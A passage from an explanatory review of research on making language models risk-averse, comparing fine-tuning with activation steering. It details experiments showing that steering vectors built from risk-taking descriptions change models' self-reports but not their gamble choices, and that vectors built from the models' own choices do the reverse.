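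E[·] is the average over the gamble's outcomes, and α, here 0.01 per dollar, sets the strength of the risk aversion. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38. The target chooser would take a sure $39 over this gamble, but not a sure $37.

One test item shows what the formula demands at higher stakes. The model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two options:

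- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The expected values are $14,280 and $678,800, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the larger prize. The certainty equivalents are about −$69,803 and −$69,849, so the target chooser takes the smaller one. This chooser considers both options nearly as bad as losing the whole $70,000, and prefers the smaller prize almost entirely because its chance of loss is 14% rather than 22%. On items like this one, a model could give the right answer just by picking the option less likely to lose money. Zhang and colleagues included a separate set of items to catch models that had become too cautious.

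*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* compared activation steering with three kinds of fine-tuning, all using low-stakes gambles. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers. Tie training was the same except that 300 of the questions had two or three options tied for best. Direct preference optimisation used 600 pairs of answers to train the model to favour the cautious answer over the one with the higher expected value. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then made the safe choice at astronomically high stakes. The paper's July 2026 abstract gives higher figures than its conference listing.

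| Method | Conference listing | July 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.45% | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | about 70% |
| Tie training | 67% | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46% | 52% |
| Activation steering | "performing poorly" | 39% |

The listing describes steering as poor on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. For Qwen, that description doesn't fit well with the rise from 2% to 39% under steering. In both accounts, fine-tuning worked better on Qwen. Even after the most successful training, the model failed to make the safe choice about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider too often for a reliable failsafe.

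Fine-tuning's lead may also depend on the test format. Dhoot and colleagues applied the same three training methods to two newer Qwen models, then varied how they presented the decisions. They embedded the choice in a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the list of options. The fine-tuned models made the target choice in only 46% to 57% of these cases on average. Without a list of options, they often repeated their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Some of their learned caution evidently depended on how the questions were presented.

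### The realization effect

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less once they have sold the shares and realized the loss. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models show this effect, whether a model's activations distinguish paper results from realized ones, and whether steering along that distinction changes risk-taking.

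The first tests used prompts alone. Twenty-five models read stories about earlier gains and losses, then chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a slot-machine risk level from 1 to 5. They gave 54,450 responses across 11 conditions. The stories affected the models' choices, but not in the way they affect people's. For example, larger realized losses led the models to wager more, whereas people tend to wager less.

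For the second test, the researchers used Gemma 3 4B, a smaller and newer model than the one Zhu and colleagues steered. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 by subtracting the average activation for paper prompts from the average for realized prompts. They then checked the vector on new pairs by measuring how far each activation extends in its direction (the projection). The realized prompt had the larger projection in 91% of the 756 validation pairs and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. The activations therefore contain information about whether a result is realized.

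This information had almost no relation to the risks Gemma took. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. Controlling for the topic, the amounts and other features of the prompts reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in wager was 0.07.

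To test whether the direction could change Gemma's risk-taking, Walsh and Barkett added the vector, scaled to length 1, at the final token of 648 prompts. They compared Gemma's written answers with its unsteered ones. A positive dose pushes towards "realized" and a negative dose towards "paper".

| Dose | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
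| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero at every dose, and wagers rose slightly whichever direction the researchers steered the model. The risk levels did fall as the dose rose, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

Walsh and Barkett argue that weak doses can't explain the result, since even a weak negative dose should at least have reversed the direction of the effect. That argument isn't decisive, because a small dose can change the log-odds without changing the number the model writes. The projections are better evidence. Among the prompts that asked for a choice, the projections of the realized and paper versions differed by 137 on average. If the researchers measured that gap with the same unit-length vector, a dose of 150 was slightly larger than it.

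In a check on the vector, steering at this layer and token position barely changed how Gemma labeled stories as realized or paper, even though the vector came from that distinction. Gemma labeled 14% of the stories "realized" without steering, 20% at +100 and 12% at −100. Its accuracy stayed near chance in all three conditions, and some prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake.

The study shows that a direction may have little influence on what the model does even if an observer can read information from it. It doesn't show that Gemma's risk-taking resists steering in general, because the vector separated realized from paper results rather than bold from cautious choices, and the researchers tried only one layer and one token position. The problem also applies to Zhu and colleagues' method. Lasso regression also selects a direction for how well it predicts, so they needed the steering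 test to learn whether the direction affected choices. Researchers in other 2025 studies instead trained their vectors, adjusting them until the model's output changed.

### When steering fails or damages the output

Steering is unreliable for many behaviours besides risk-taking. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the strength of steering varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and that it can weaken when the test prompts differ from those used to build the vector. So a result from four gambles in one prompt format may not carry over to an investment decision.

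*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that greater agreement among the examples behind a vector predicts more successful steering. It measures agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. In the two-number model from the first section, the differences (2, 2) and (2, 0) gave the vector (2, 1), with an agreement of about 0.92. If the differences had been (2, 2) and (2, −2), the vector would have been (2, 0) and the agreement about 0.71, because the second numbers have opposite signs.

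The size of the gap between positive and negative examples seems to matter much less. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impressions of famous people. Across these behaviours, the correlation between gap size and steering success was −0.05.

Bas and Novak had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies from 0 to 100. Steering expressed personality traits about as well as prompting did (90.8 against 87.9) but was much worse at impressions of public figures (51.4 against 89.1). This is mildly encouraging for risk-taking, which resembles a personality trait more than a body of facts. But steered replies were less coherent, averaging 49.3 against about 88 with prompting, and less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 against around 80. The steering averages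 seem to cover a range of strengths, including very high ones, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. The target behaviour became more pronounced only up to a moderate strength and then faded.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this damage. Zhu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1, so their scores, like those on the balloon task, exclude every other reply. Walsh and Barkett could see the damage because their model wrote out its answers. Their task required exactly two whole numbers, and at a dose of −50, about a third of the replies did not meet that requirement.

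Steering can also change more than its target. When Braun and colleagues steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxic language, its summaries became more negative in tone, though steering the tone barely changed toxicity. A vector for risk-taking could also make a model more cheerful or more careless, and either change might lead to more gambling. *SteerCheck* (2026) addresses the broader question of which controls researchers need before they can attribute an effect to the concept a vector is named after.

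Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers also choose steering doses almost entirely in single-turn chat, although developers increasingly use the same models as agents that call tools over many steps.

Models that reason at length before answering may need a different approach. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the dose from +5 to −5 raised the share of biased answers from 31% to 69% without producing any incoherent replies. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but extra training on reasoning, the same approach changed the share only slightly and in no consistent direction at the four layers they tested. Steering had room to work, because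 the reasoning model still gave many biased answers on some kinds of question, and its activations still distinguished biased from unbiased answers.

Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to a fixed vector at a standard strength, and a vector whose strength changes during the reasoning might do better. Zhu and colleagues read Gemma's choice from the first token of its answer, before it could reason. A vector that changes an immediate choice may have much less effect on a model that first writes hundreds of tokens comparing the gamble with the sure amount.

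## One added direction tested on choices and on self-report

Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma's gambling but never asked it to describe its own caution. Kocielnik and colleagues tested both choices and self-reports. They added each of their vectors while a model played the card and balloon tasks, and again while it answered DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory. They ran every questionnaire item and every game in a separate conversation. In a shared conversation, the model might have followed its earlier answers, as in the prompting study by Kocielnik and colleagues, and a vector that changed only one output could have appeared to change both.

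All four models had to answer immediately. This matters most for Ministral, because the researchers used a version trained to reason before answering.

### Nine recipes in four families

The researchers built vectors in nine ways, to find out whether the source of a vector determines which output it changes.

| Family | Recipe | Source of the risk-seeking side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Task-Command | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" |
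| Task instructions | Task-Intent | "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" |
| Own choices | Choice-Contrast | No text: games in which the model favours high numbers |
| Own choices | Choice-Probe | The same idea, with more games and a trained classifier |
| Risk dispositions | Risk-Domains | "goes skydiving, whitewater rafting, or mountain climbing without hesitation" |
| Risk dispositions | Thrill-Seeking | "is easily bored by routine and predictability" |
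| Risk dispositions | Risk-Persona | The model's own replies while it plays a "risk-seeking and bold" character |
| Big Five profiles | OCEAN-Profile | "extremely careless, lazy, unreliable, and inattentive to details" |
| Big Five profiles | OCEAN-Composed | Five vectors, one per trait, added or subtracted to match a risk-taker's profile |

Each text has a cautious counterpart, such as "Be extremely cautious" for Task-Command. Most of the vectors are differences in means between the texts and their counterparts.

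The task instructions name the game. Task-Intent uses four first-person sentences, three about what the player intends to do and one about the player's confidence in doing it. They follow the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory also used for the specific questions in the prompting study. The researchers placed each sentence before each of eight rounds of the game and recorded the activation at the point where the model would answer. This produced 32 activations for each side.

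Risk-Domains has six pairs of descriptions, one for each area of risk in DOSPERT, and Thrill-Seeking has five pairs based on research into sensation-seeking. Both put the description after "Act as if you're someone who", then record activations over 16 neutral snippets of text. OCEAN-Profile works similarly, with fifteen phrases per side, three for each Big Five trait. None of its phrases mentions risk, though "bold" and "intellectually adventurous" come close.

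Risk-Persona is the messiest recipe. The model answers twelve open questions as a bold character and as a cautious one, and the vector comes from its activations during the replies. Asked about a free afternoon, Qwen described skateboarding as the bold character and reading an article from a reputable source as the cautious one. But three of the questions concern planning, deadlines or keeping track of tasks, so the characters also differ in how organised they are. The researchers also didn't filter the replies. OLMo answered the free-afternoon question by pointing out that an AI has no free time, and that reply still counted towards its vector.

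### Directions built without any text

To make an own-choice direction for the card task, the researchers started with 32 versions of the game, called boards, which differed in the number of loss cards and the sizes of the gain and the loss. For each board they calculated the number of cards the model would turn on average:

E[k] = Σ k × P(k)

P(k) is the probability that the model answers k. In the invented example from the section on measurement, the unsteered model gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.03 to 5, 12, 20 and 32 cards, so its average answer was 9.1 cards.

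The researchers then ranked the boards by this average. For Choice-Contrast, they subtracted the mean activation on the lower 16 boards from the mean on the upper 16. For Choice-Probe, they used 60 boards, compressed each activation to its 25 main components, and trained a logistic regression to tell the upper half from the lower half. They converted the regression's weights back to the original dimensions and used the result as the vector. They also made separate versions of both vectors from the balloon task.

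These directions come from a model's own preferences, as does the sampling vector of Zhu and colleagues, and they share part of that vector's weakness. A model that plays sensibly will turn more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains, so the upper boards are probably better ones. The directions may therefore partly encode that the odds are good, and adding one could make a model turn more cards without changing its attitude to risk. Boards with identical odds and payoffs but different wording would separate the two possibilities, provided the wording changed the model's answers enough to rank the boards.

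### Setting the dose

The vectors from different recipes have very different lengths, and a push that barely affects one model can overwhelm another. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore scaled each vector to length 1 and used this steering rule:

h′ = h + α·σ·v̂

Here v̂ is the scaled vector, α is the dose, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along v̂. If σ is 3, a dose of 1 adds 3 units along v̂ and a dose of 2 adds 6. The researchers added this amount at every token and at every second layer through the middle of the model, eight or nine layers in all.

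They ran every test once at +α and once at −α, and subtracted the second score from the first to get what they call the swing. If the log-odds of turning more than 16 cards are −1.2 at +1 and −2.0 at −1, the swing is 0.8. A positive swing means the vector works in the intended direction.

The researchers calculated σ separately for each game and questionnaire, so the vector has the same direction and standardised dose everywhere, but its absolute length can differ between a card game and DOSPERT. If activations during a card game vary little along a direction built from personality descriptions, σ will be small and the model will receive a weaker push in the game than in the questionnaire. The tests at higher doses, described below, make this an unlikely explanation for the main result.

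The injection layers also differed slightly between models, running from 29% to 86% of the way through Qwen and from about 25% to 75% of the way through the other three. This could affect comparisons between models, but it can't explain why a vector changes one output and not the other, because within each model the researchers used the same layers for choices and self-reports. They did not inject vectors into the final layers. Zhu and colleagues had the most success with choices at a layer closer to the output than any used here, so a dispositional direction might still affect choices if added there.

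### How large an effect has to be

To measure how much adding any vector changes a model's answers, the researchers tested eight random vectors per model under four system prompts, which gave 32 swings for each game and questionnaire. The standard deviation of those swings is one control SD. For example, if the random swings on the card task have a standard deviation of 0.02, a steering vector's swing of 0.8 equals 40 control SDs.

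An effect counts only if it is more than 3.5 control SDs from the random vectors' average, in the intended direction. This threshold comes from the t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of random vectors, where 99% of values fall between −3.499 and 3.499. If the effects were normally distributed with a known SD, 2.58 would be enough, but eight vectors give only a rough estimate of the SD. About one random vector in 200 should pass by chance, so 40 tests should produce about 0.2 false positives.

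Testing whether the average swing differs from zero would have been much too lenient. The researchers averaged each effect over 20 conditions, which makes the average so precise that a change of a fraction of a card could count as significant. The conditions combined four system prompts (none, or an instruction to act as a makeup artist, a political columnist or a web developer) with different sets of layers and different versions of the recipe. In the shortest version of Task-Command, the whole risk-seeking text is "Maximize risk." An effect that remains after averaging over these conditions doesn't depend on one favorable wording.

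Expressing steering effects in control SDs also makes the models easier to compare. On the card task, steering effects were spread about ten times as widely in Qwen as in Ministral. Random vectors disturbed Qwen more too, and dividing by their spread reduced the difference to less than a factor of two. The correction also narrowed the differences between models on the balloon task and the Big Five Inventory. On DOSPERT, however, it widened the gap between the most and least responsive models from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold, so averages over all four models are least trustworthy there.

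### What each family changed

Each test in the table below uses one recipe in one model on one game or questionnaire, at a dose of 1. For the first two families, choice tests use vectors built from the game being tested. Effects are medians, in control SDs.

| Family | Choice tests passed | Effect on choices | Self-report tests passed | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
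| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | – | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40 for both dispositional families | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 31 of 40 for both dispositional families | 8.9 |

Dispositional vectors, which were built from descriptions of a risk-taking person, changed how the models described themselves but affected their choices no more than random vectors did. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed what the models chose but not how they described themselves. Since the dispositional vectors did change questionnaire answers, their failure on the games can't be explained by their having no effect on the models. Even the Risk-Domains vector failed on the card task, although one of the descriptions used to build it mentions betting a large sum on a hand of cards.

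Random vectors barely move these scores, so a control SD is a small unit and an effect of 42 control SDs is smaller than it sounds. A typical swing for the card-based Choice-Contrast vector was 0.85 in log-odds, which would raise a 10% chance of turning more than 16 cards at dose −1 to about 21% at +1. For Choice-Probe, the typical swing was 1.77, which would raise the same 10% chance to 39%. Elsewhere the paper gives much larger card-task swings of 4.6 and 6.1 for the two recipes, apparently because it combines the four models differently there and Qwen responds strongly.

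The own-choice directions may also have an unfair advantage. The researchers recorded the activations for these directions at the point in the game where the model gives its answer, then tested the directions on an answer to the same game. They recorded the activations for the dispositional directions over neutral text. A vector may change choices mainly because of where the researchers recorded its activations.

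Kocielnik and colleagues have two replies. First, the task-instruction vectors were also recorded at the answer position, yet they lost most of their effect on choices once the researchers removed cues about wording and quantity (see the next section). So recording at that position isn't enough to make a vector change choices, though recording elsewhere could still weaken its effect. Second, the same texts produce a similar pattern when the model reads them as prompts, which involve no recording position. That comparison covers the descriptions and instructions but not the own-choice family, which has no text to put in a prompt. The simplest direct test would be to record the risk descriptions at the answer position of the card game.

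### The two questionnaires respond differently

Task instructions moved DOSPERT about five times as far as the Big Five Inventory, which makes sense because DOSPERT asks directly about risky activities. Most of that effect came from Task-Intent. Its card and balloon versions both passed on DOSPERT in every model, with effects between 12 and 192 control SDs. Task-Command passed in five of its eight DOSPERT tests, and its card version made OLMo report slightly more caution. A vector built from a sentence about intending to seek gains may shift questionnaire answers more easily than one built from an order to flip cards, because the sentence is closer to a self-description.

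The dispositional families did not affect DOSPERT more than the Big Five. Risk dispositions had a median effect of 7.1 on the Big Five and 5.8 on DOSPERT, and for Big Five profiles the figures were 8.9 and 8.8. The DOSPERT effects differed sharply between models. In Qwen and OLMo, the Thrill-Seeking and OCEAN-Composed vectors changed DOSPERT by between −4.3 and +1.2 control SDs. In Llama and Ministral they raised it by at least 6.6, and they raised the Big Five risk score by at least that much in all four models. So in half the models, a vector built from descriptions of a thrill-seeker did not make the model report being more likely to go bungee jumping or bet at the races.

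One possible reason is that the descriptions are phrased like the Big Five items. The descriptions begin "Act as if you're someone who", and the Big Five items begin "I see myself as someone who", while DOSPERT items just name an activity. But when the researchers dropped that opening from the descriptions, the effects on both questionnaires changed together, which counts against this explanation.

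The Big Five risk score is only indirect evidence that a model describes itself as bolder. Risk-Persona's vector raised openness most, but it also raised the other four traits, including conscientiousness, which lowers the score. This looks more like a general readiness to agree with statements than a model describing itself as a risk-taker. The vectors from the Big Five family come from descriptions of the traits the Big Five questionnaire measures, so their success on it mainly confirms that they work as built, and their failure on the games is more informative.

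### Own-choice vectors that reached the questionnaires

The own-choice directions had a median self-report effect of 1.8 control SDs, well inside the range of random vectors. Choice-Contrast built from cards did slightly better, with an effect of 4.0 on the Big Five (interval 0.6 to 6.0). The balloon version of Choice-Contrast and both versions of Choice-Probe had effects of 0.9.

Some individual models depart from the median result. Kocielnik and colleagues list 32 self-report swings for the own-choice directions, covering four vectors, four models and two questionnaires. Eight of the 32 exceed 3.5 control SDs towards greater reported risk-taking, compared with about one in 200 expected by chance. Four of those eight come from the card-based Choice-Contrast vector in OLMo and Ministral. In Ministral, that vector moved card choices by 21.3 control SDs, the Big Five score by 6.5 and DOSPERT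 by 15.0. The DOSPERT figure is somewhat suspect because of the scaling problem, but the vector still moved both choices and self-reports. The separation between the two is therefore a strong tendency across these models, but the exceptions are large enough to matter to anyone working with only one of them.

### From cards to balloons

Adding a vector built from card choices hardly made a model pump balloons further, which suggests that the own-choice directions don't capture a general willingness to take risks. The table shows typical swings in log-odds.

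| Vector | Built from | Swing on cards | Swing on balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-Contrast | Cards | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Choice-Contrast | Balloons | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Choice-Probe | Cards | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Choice-Probe | Balloons | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Overall, a vector built from one game had only 7% (interval 3% to 13%) as much effect on the other game as that game's own vector. This also rules out a crude preference for large numbers, which would have raised both scores. The vectors may instead encode something specific to each game, such as how favourable the current board is.

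These vectors change the model's choices without changing its self-reports, but this is weak evidence that the model has no general disposition toward risk. A direction that doesn't transfer from the card task to the balloon task is unlikely to change the model's answers about skiing, tax returns and its own personality. A general disposition may still exist that the method used to find these vectors missed.

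The card and balloon games are also similar tests, since both record a single decision, a limit the researchers acknowledge. With only 7% transfer between them, we have little basis for predicting how any of these vectors would affect an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

### Raising the dose

To test whether stronger steering would make the dispositional directions change choices, the researchers raised the dose in steps from 0.5 to 8. They measured the random vectors again at every dose, since these also cause more disruption when they are stronger. At a dose of 8, random vectors disturbed the questionnaires five to nine times as much as at a dose of 1, and the games two to seven times as much. An effect that stays level in control SDs as the dose rises has therefore grown considerably in log-odds.

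The table shows average effects, in control SDs, for the two families that changed choices. The averages are higher than the medians given earlier because a few effects are very large. Only Choice-Contrast represents the own-choice family in the table.

| Family and output | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 | Dose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, choices | 4.5 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
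| Task instructions, self-report | 20.3 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 24.5 |
| Own choices, choices | 37.1 | 65.4 | 105.9 | 105.2 | 82.3 |
| Own choices, self-report | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The dispositional families' average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 at every dose, while their effect on self-reports ranged from 4.6 to 10.6. If a small σ had weakened dispositional steering in the games, the eightfold increase in dose should have produced some general effect on choices.

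The score of 0 out of 40 applies only to a dose of 1, because some individual results changed at higher doses. From a dose of 2, the Risk-Domains and OCEAN-Composed vectors made Qwen more cautious on the card task, the opposite of the intended effect, and Thrill-Seeking did the same from a dose of 4. From a dose of 3, some dispositional vectors increased risk-taking by between 3.5 and 6.2 control SDs, and Risk-Domains did so in three models. All but one of these increases occurred on the balloon task, where valid answers receive only about 4% of the probability. Kocielnik and colleagues treat these effects as side effects particular to a model and a task. The effects went both ways, which supports that reading, but Risk-Domains is the recipe whose descriptions mention gambling, so it may still have a weak real effect on the balloon task.

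The own-choice effect fell above a dose of 4 because the score had little room left to move and the models had started to break down. At a dose of 8, half of the steered answers lay within two cards or pumps of the lowest or highest number allowed. In 5 of 16 card tests and 6 of 16 balloon tests, the probability of giving any valid answer had dropped by more than half.

The researchers didn't raise the dose for Risk-Persona or Choice-Probe. They had only eight vectors for each dispositional family, too few to rule out a modest change with dose.

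### The same texts as prompts

A vector built from a text may lose much of what the text would do if the model read it. The researchers therefore gave the models the texts themselves as system prompts, in bold and cautious versions, and repeated all four tests. They scored each result by its behavioural share:

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the swing in choices and s is the swing in self-reports. If a prompt moves choices by 1 and self-reports by 3, the share is 0.25. The share is 1 when only choices move and negative when choices move the wrong way. The table shows the median over the four models.

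| Recipe | Share when steering | Share when prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Task-Command, cards | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Task-Command, balloons | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Task-Intent, cards | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Task-Intent, balloons | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Thrill-Seeking | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Risk-Domains | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| OCEAN-Profile | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Texts that favoured choices when used as vectors also tended to favour them when used as prompts. Across the 28 combinations of text and model, the rank correlation between the two shares was 0.62 (interval 0.33 to 0.80). Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 and was never statistically significant, though each of these correlations used only seven texts.

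Task-Intent changed the most between vector and prompt. The vector mainly moved self-reports, while the prompt moved choices slightly more than self-reports. A model that reads "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" can treat it as an instruction for the current game, whereas the vector adds no sentence to follow.

Prompts also had a median effect 11 times that of steering at a dose of 1. Even at a dose of 8, the Thrill-Seeking vector had about a fifth of the corresponding prompt's effect on self-reports and less than a tenth of its effect on choices. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-reports and choices doesn't depend on steering being weak, because the full-strength descriptions in the prompts also changed mostly self-reports.

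That reading fairly describes the balance between the two outputs, but the share doesn't measure absolute size. When the descriptions were in the prompts, all 12 results for the dispositional texts were positive, so every description moved choices at least slightly in the intended direction. In OLMo the shares reached 0.34 for Risk-Domains and 0.44 for OCEAN-Profile. The result for prompting is therefore less all-or-nothing than the result for steering, which moved choices no more than random vectors did.

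Han and colleagues found no such effect on card choices, but their prompts described self-control, and they scored the models' written answers. A description of a bold person may raise the log-odds of a high number without making a model turn over more cards.

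## Why choices and self-reports respond to different directions

Task-instruction vectors were the only family that clearly changed both choices and self-reports, so they looked most like a general representation of risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by removing parts of each vector and measuring how much of its effect remained. They also compared the vectors' directions and tried combining vectors from different families.

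### How similar the directions are

The researchers computed the absolute cosine between the vectors from every pair of recipes at each layer, then averaged over layers and models. They compared vectors within a layer because a recipe's direction changes with depth. For most recipes, vectors two layers apart have an absolute cosine of about 0.5, and vectors eight layers apart are almost as unrelated as random vectors.

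Pairs of vectors for the same channel (choices or self-reports) had much higher absolute cosines than pairs for different channels. This comparison leaves out task instructions, which change both channels. The gap averaged 0.41 (interval 0.35 to 0.53) and was large in all four models. Vectors for different channels were nearly orthogonal at every depth. In a regression, the families that a pair came from explained 60% of the variation in cosine, while depth added 4.5% and the model 0.6%.

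A significance test adds little here. Only seven recipes have a channel label, two for choices and five for self-reports, so there are 21 ways to assign the labels. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, and the test gave that value for every model. Kocielnik and colleagues advise against treating these p-values as evidence and point instead to the size and consistency of the gap.

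The cosines between the choice and self-report vectors may also partly reflect where the researchers recorded the activations. Both choice vectors come from the answer position of a game, while the self-report vectors come from neutral text or from replies in character.

Even a cosine of zero wouldn't prove that two vectors work through separate mechanisms. In the two-number model from the first section, the vector (2, 1) adds 1 to the log-odds of taking the gamble. The vector (7, −9) also adds 1, because 0.4 × 7 − 0.2 × 9 = 1, but its cosine with (2, 1) is only about 0.2. The two vectors differ by a multiple of (1, −2), which has no effect on the log-odds. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a general version of this for a linear approximation of the later layers. If some directions have no effect on the output,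 infinitely many vectors produce the same output.

The experiments are less convincing than the proof. For traits such as politeness and formality, they compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors along the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet classifiers scored the steered texts almost the same. But vectors that barely affect a trait would also produce similar scores, which may explain why one pair gave similar results despite pointing in partly opposite directions.

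Other work also cautions against assuming that dissimilar directions act independently. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely interchangeable parts of a model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes, and some succeeded despite having little similarity to one another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) notes that orthogonal directions can induce the same behaviour, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction can change how strongly a model expresses another, even when the two are orthogonal.

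### Removing part of a vector

Projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it. Take the steering vector v = (2, 1) and the direction q = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of v along q is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from v leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part at right angles to q.

At a dose of 1, the original vector adds 1.0 to the log-odds of taking the gamble. The edited vector adds 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, so retention is 20%. The edited vector is still 45% as long as the original, so the share of length that remains doesn't reveal the share of the effect. To remove several directions, the researchers first convert them to directions q₁, q₂, … of length 1 at right angles to one another, and then subtract the part along each:

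x′ = x − Σᵢ (x·qᵢ) qᵢ

Kocielnik and colleagues used this formula in two tests. In vector editing, x is the steering vector, which they edit once before adding it. In activation editing, often called ablation, x is the model's activation, which they edit at every layer and token while the model runs.

Vector editing and activation editing can give opposite results. Suppose the steering vector is (0, 1) and the direction to remove is (1, 0). A later layer adds half of the second number to the first, and the model's answer depends only on the first number. Vector editing leaves the steering vector unchanged because (0, 1) has no component along (1, 0), so retention is 100%. Activation editing sets the first number to zero after every layer, including the one that adds half of the second number to it. This removes the steering effect before it reaches the answer, so retention is 0%.

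If vector editing greatly reduces an effect, the effect depended on the part of the vector that the researchers removed. If the effect survives, the rest of the vector is enough to produce it, though the effect may still pass through the removed direction in later layers. Activation editing can detect that dependence, but it can't easily show whether the removed direction carries information about risk or is just necessary for any internal change to alter the answer. For both tests, the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions to measure the damage that any removal causes.

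### Twelve surface cues

The text used to build the Task-Command vector includes "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector might make the model give a large number without making it more willing to take risks. To check for this and similar shortcuts, the researchers built twelve more vectors from contrasts in wording, quantity and questionnaire style.

| Type of cue | Number of vectors | Contrast |
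|---|---|---|
| Instruction to choose a quantity | 3 | Many cards against few, many pumps against few, a large number against a small one |
| Quantity without an instruction | 1 | Counting 47 books against counting 2 |
| Game vocabulary | 1 | Turning over 12 cards against opening 12 boxes |
| Numerals alone | 2 | High numerals against low ones, in isolation and at the card game's answer position |
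| Questionnaire format | 1 | A statement to rate against ordinary prose |
| Agreement with statements | 4 | The same statement rated 5 against rated 1 |

The suspicion about Task-Command was justified. In every model, its vector was more similar to the "many cards" cue than to Task-Intent, the other recipe for task instructions. The "many cards" cue also shifted card choices more than Task-Command did (by 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.9). On the balloon task, the "many pumps" cue produced a swing of 1.5, compared with 0.55 for Task-Command.

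The quantity cues changed the Big Five risk score by 0.11 to 0.29, which overlaps with the steering vectors' range of 0.15 to 0.44. An instruction to choose a large number can therefore make a model look more like a risk-taker on a questionnaire that never mentions risk. The game-vocabulary cue, which kept the number at 12, had no clear effect on any of the four tests.

The next table shows how much of each effect remained after vector editing, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the last column, the researchers removed the families that affect the other channel.

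| Family and output | Twelve cues removed | Other channel's families removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, choices | 32% (18 to 47) | 97% (90 to 104) |
| Own choices, choices | 74% (69 to 80) | 92% (85 to 99) |
| Task instructions, self-report | about 65% | 102% (96 to 108) |

The last column is good evidence that the vectors' effects don't depend on the little they share across channels. An own-choice vector keeps almost all of its effect on choices after the self-report directions are removed from it, and removing the own-choice directions from a task-instruction vector leaves its effect on self-reports intact.

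The results for task instructions in the first column are much less favourable. Removing just the cues for cards and pumps reduced the instructions' effect on choices to 43%, while removing the questionnaire-format or game-vocabulary cue made no difference. Removing about 5% of a task-instruction vector's length reduced its effect by 59%.

The 32% figure also depends on how the researchers averaged, which gave more weight to the combinations of vector and model that they measured most precisely. Dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before removal gives 14%, largely because Task-Command had a bigger effect on card choices than Task-Intent and kept a smaller share of it.

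By both calculations, task instructions without the cues behave much like descriptions of a bold person. At doses from 0.5 to 8, the remaining effect on choices averaged 1.1 to 2.2 control SDs, below the threshold of 3.5, and its interval always included zero. Over the same doses, task instructions kept about 60% of their effect on self-reports, and this remaining effect was clearly above the threshold.

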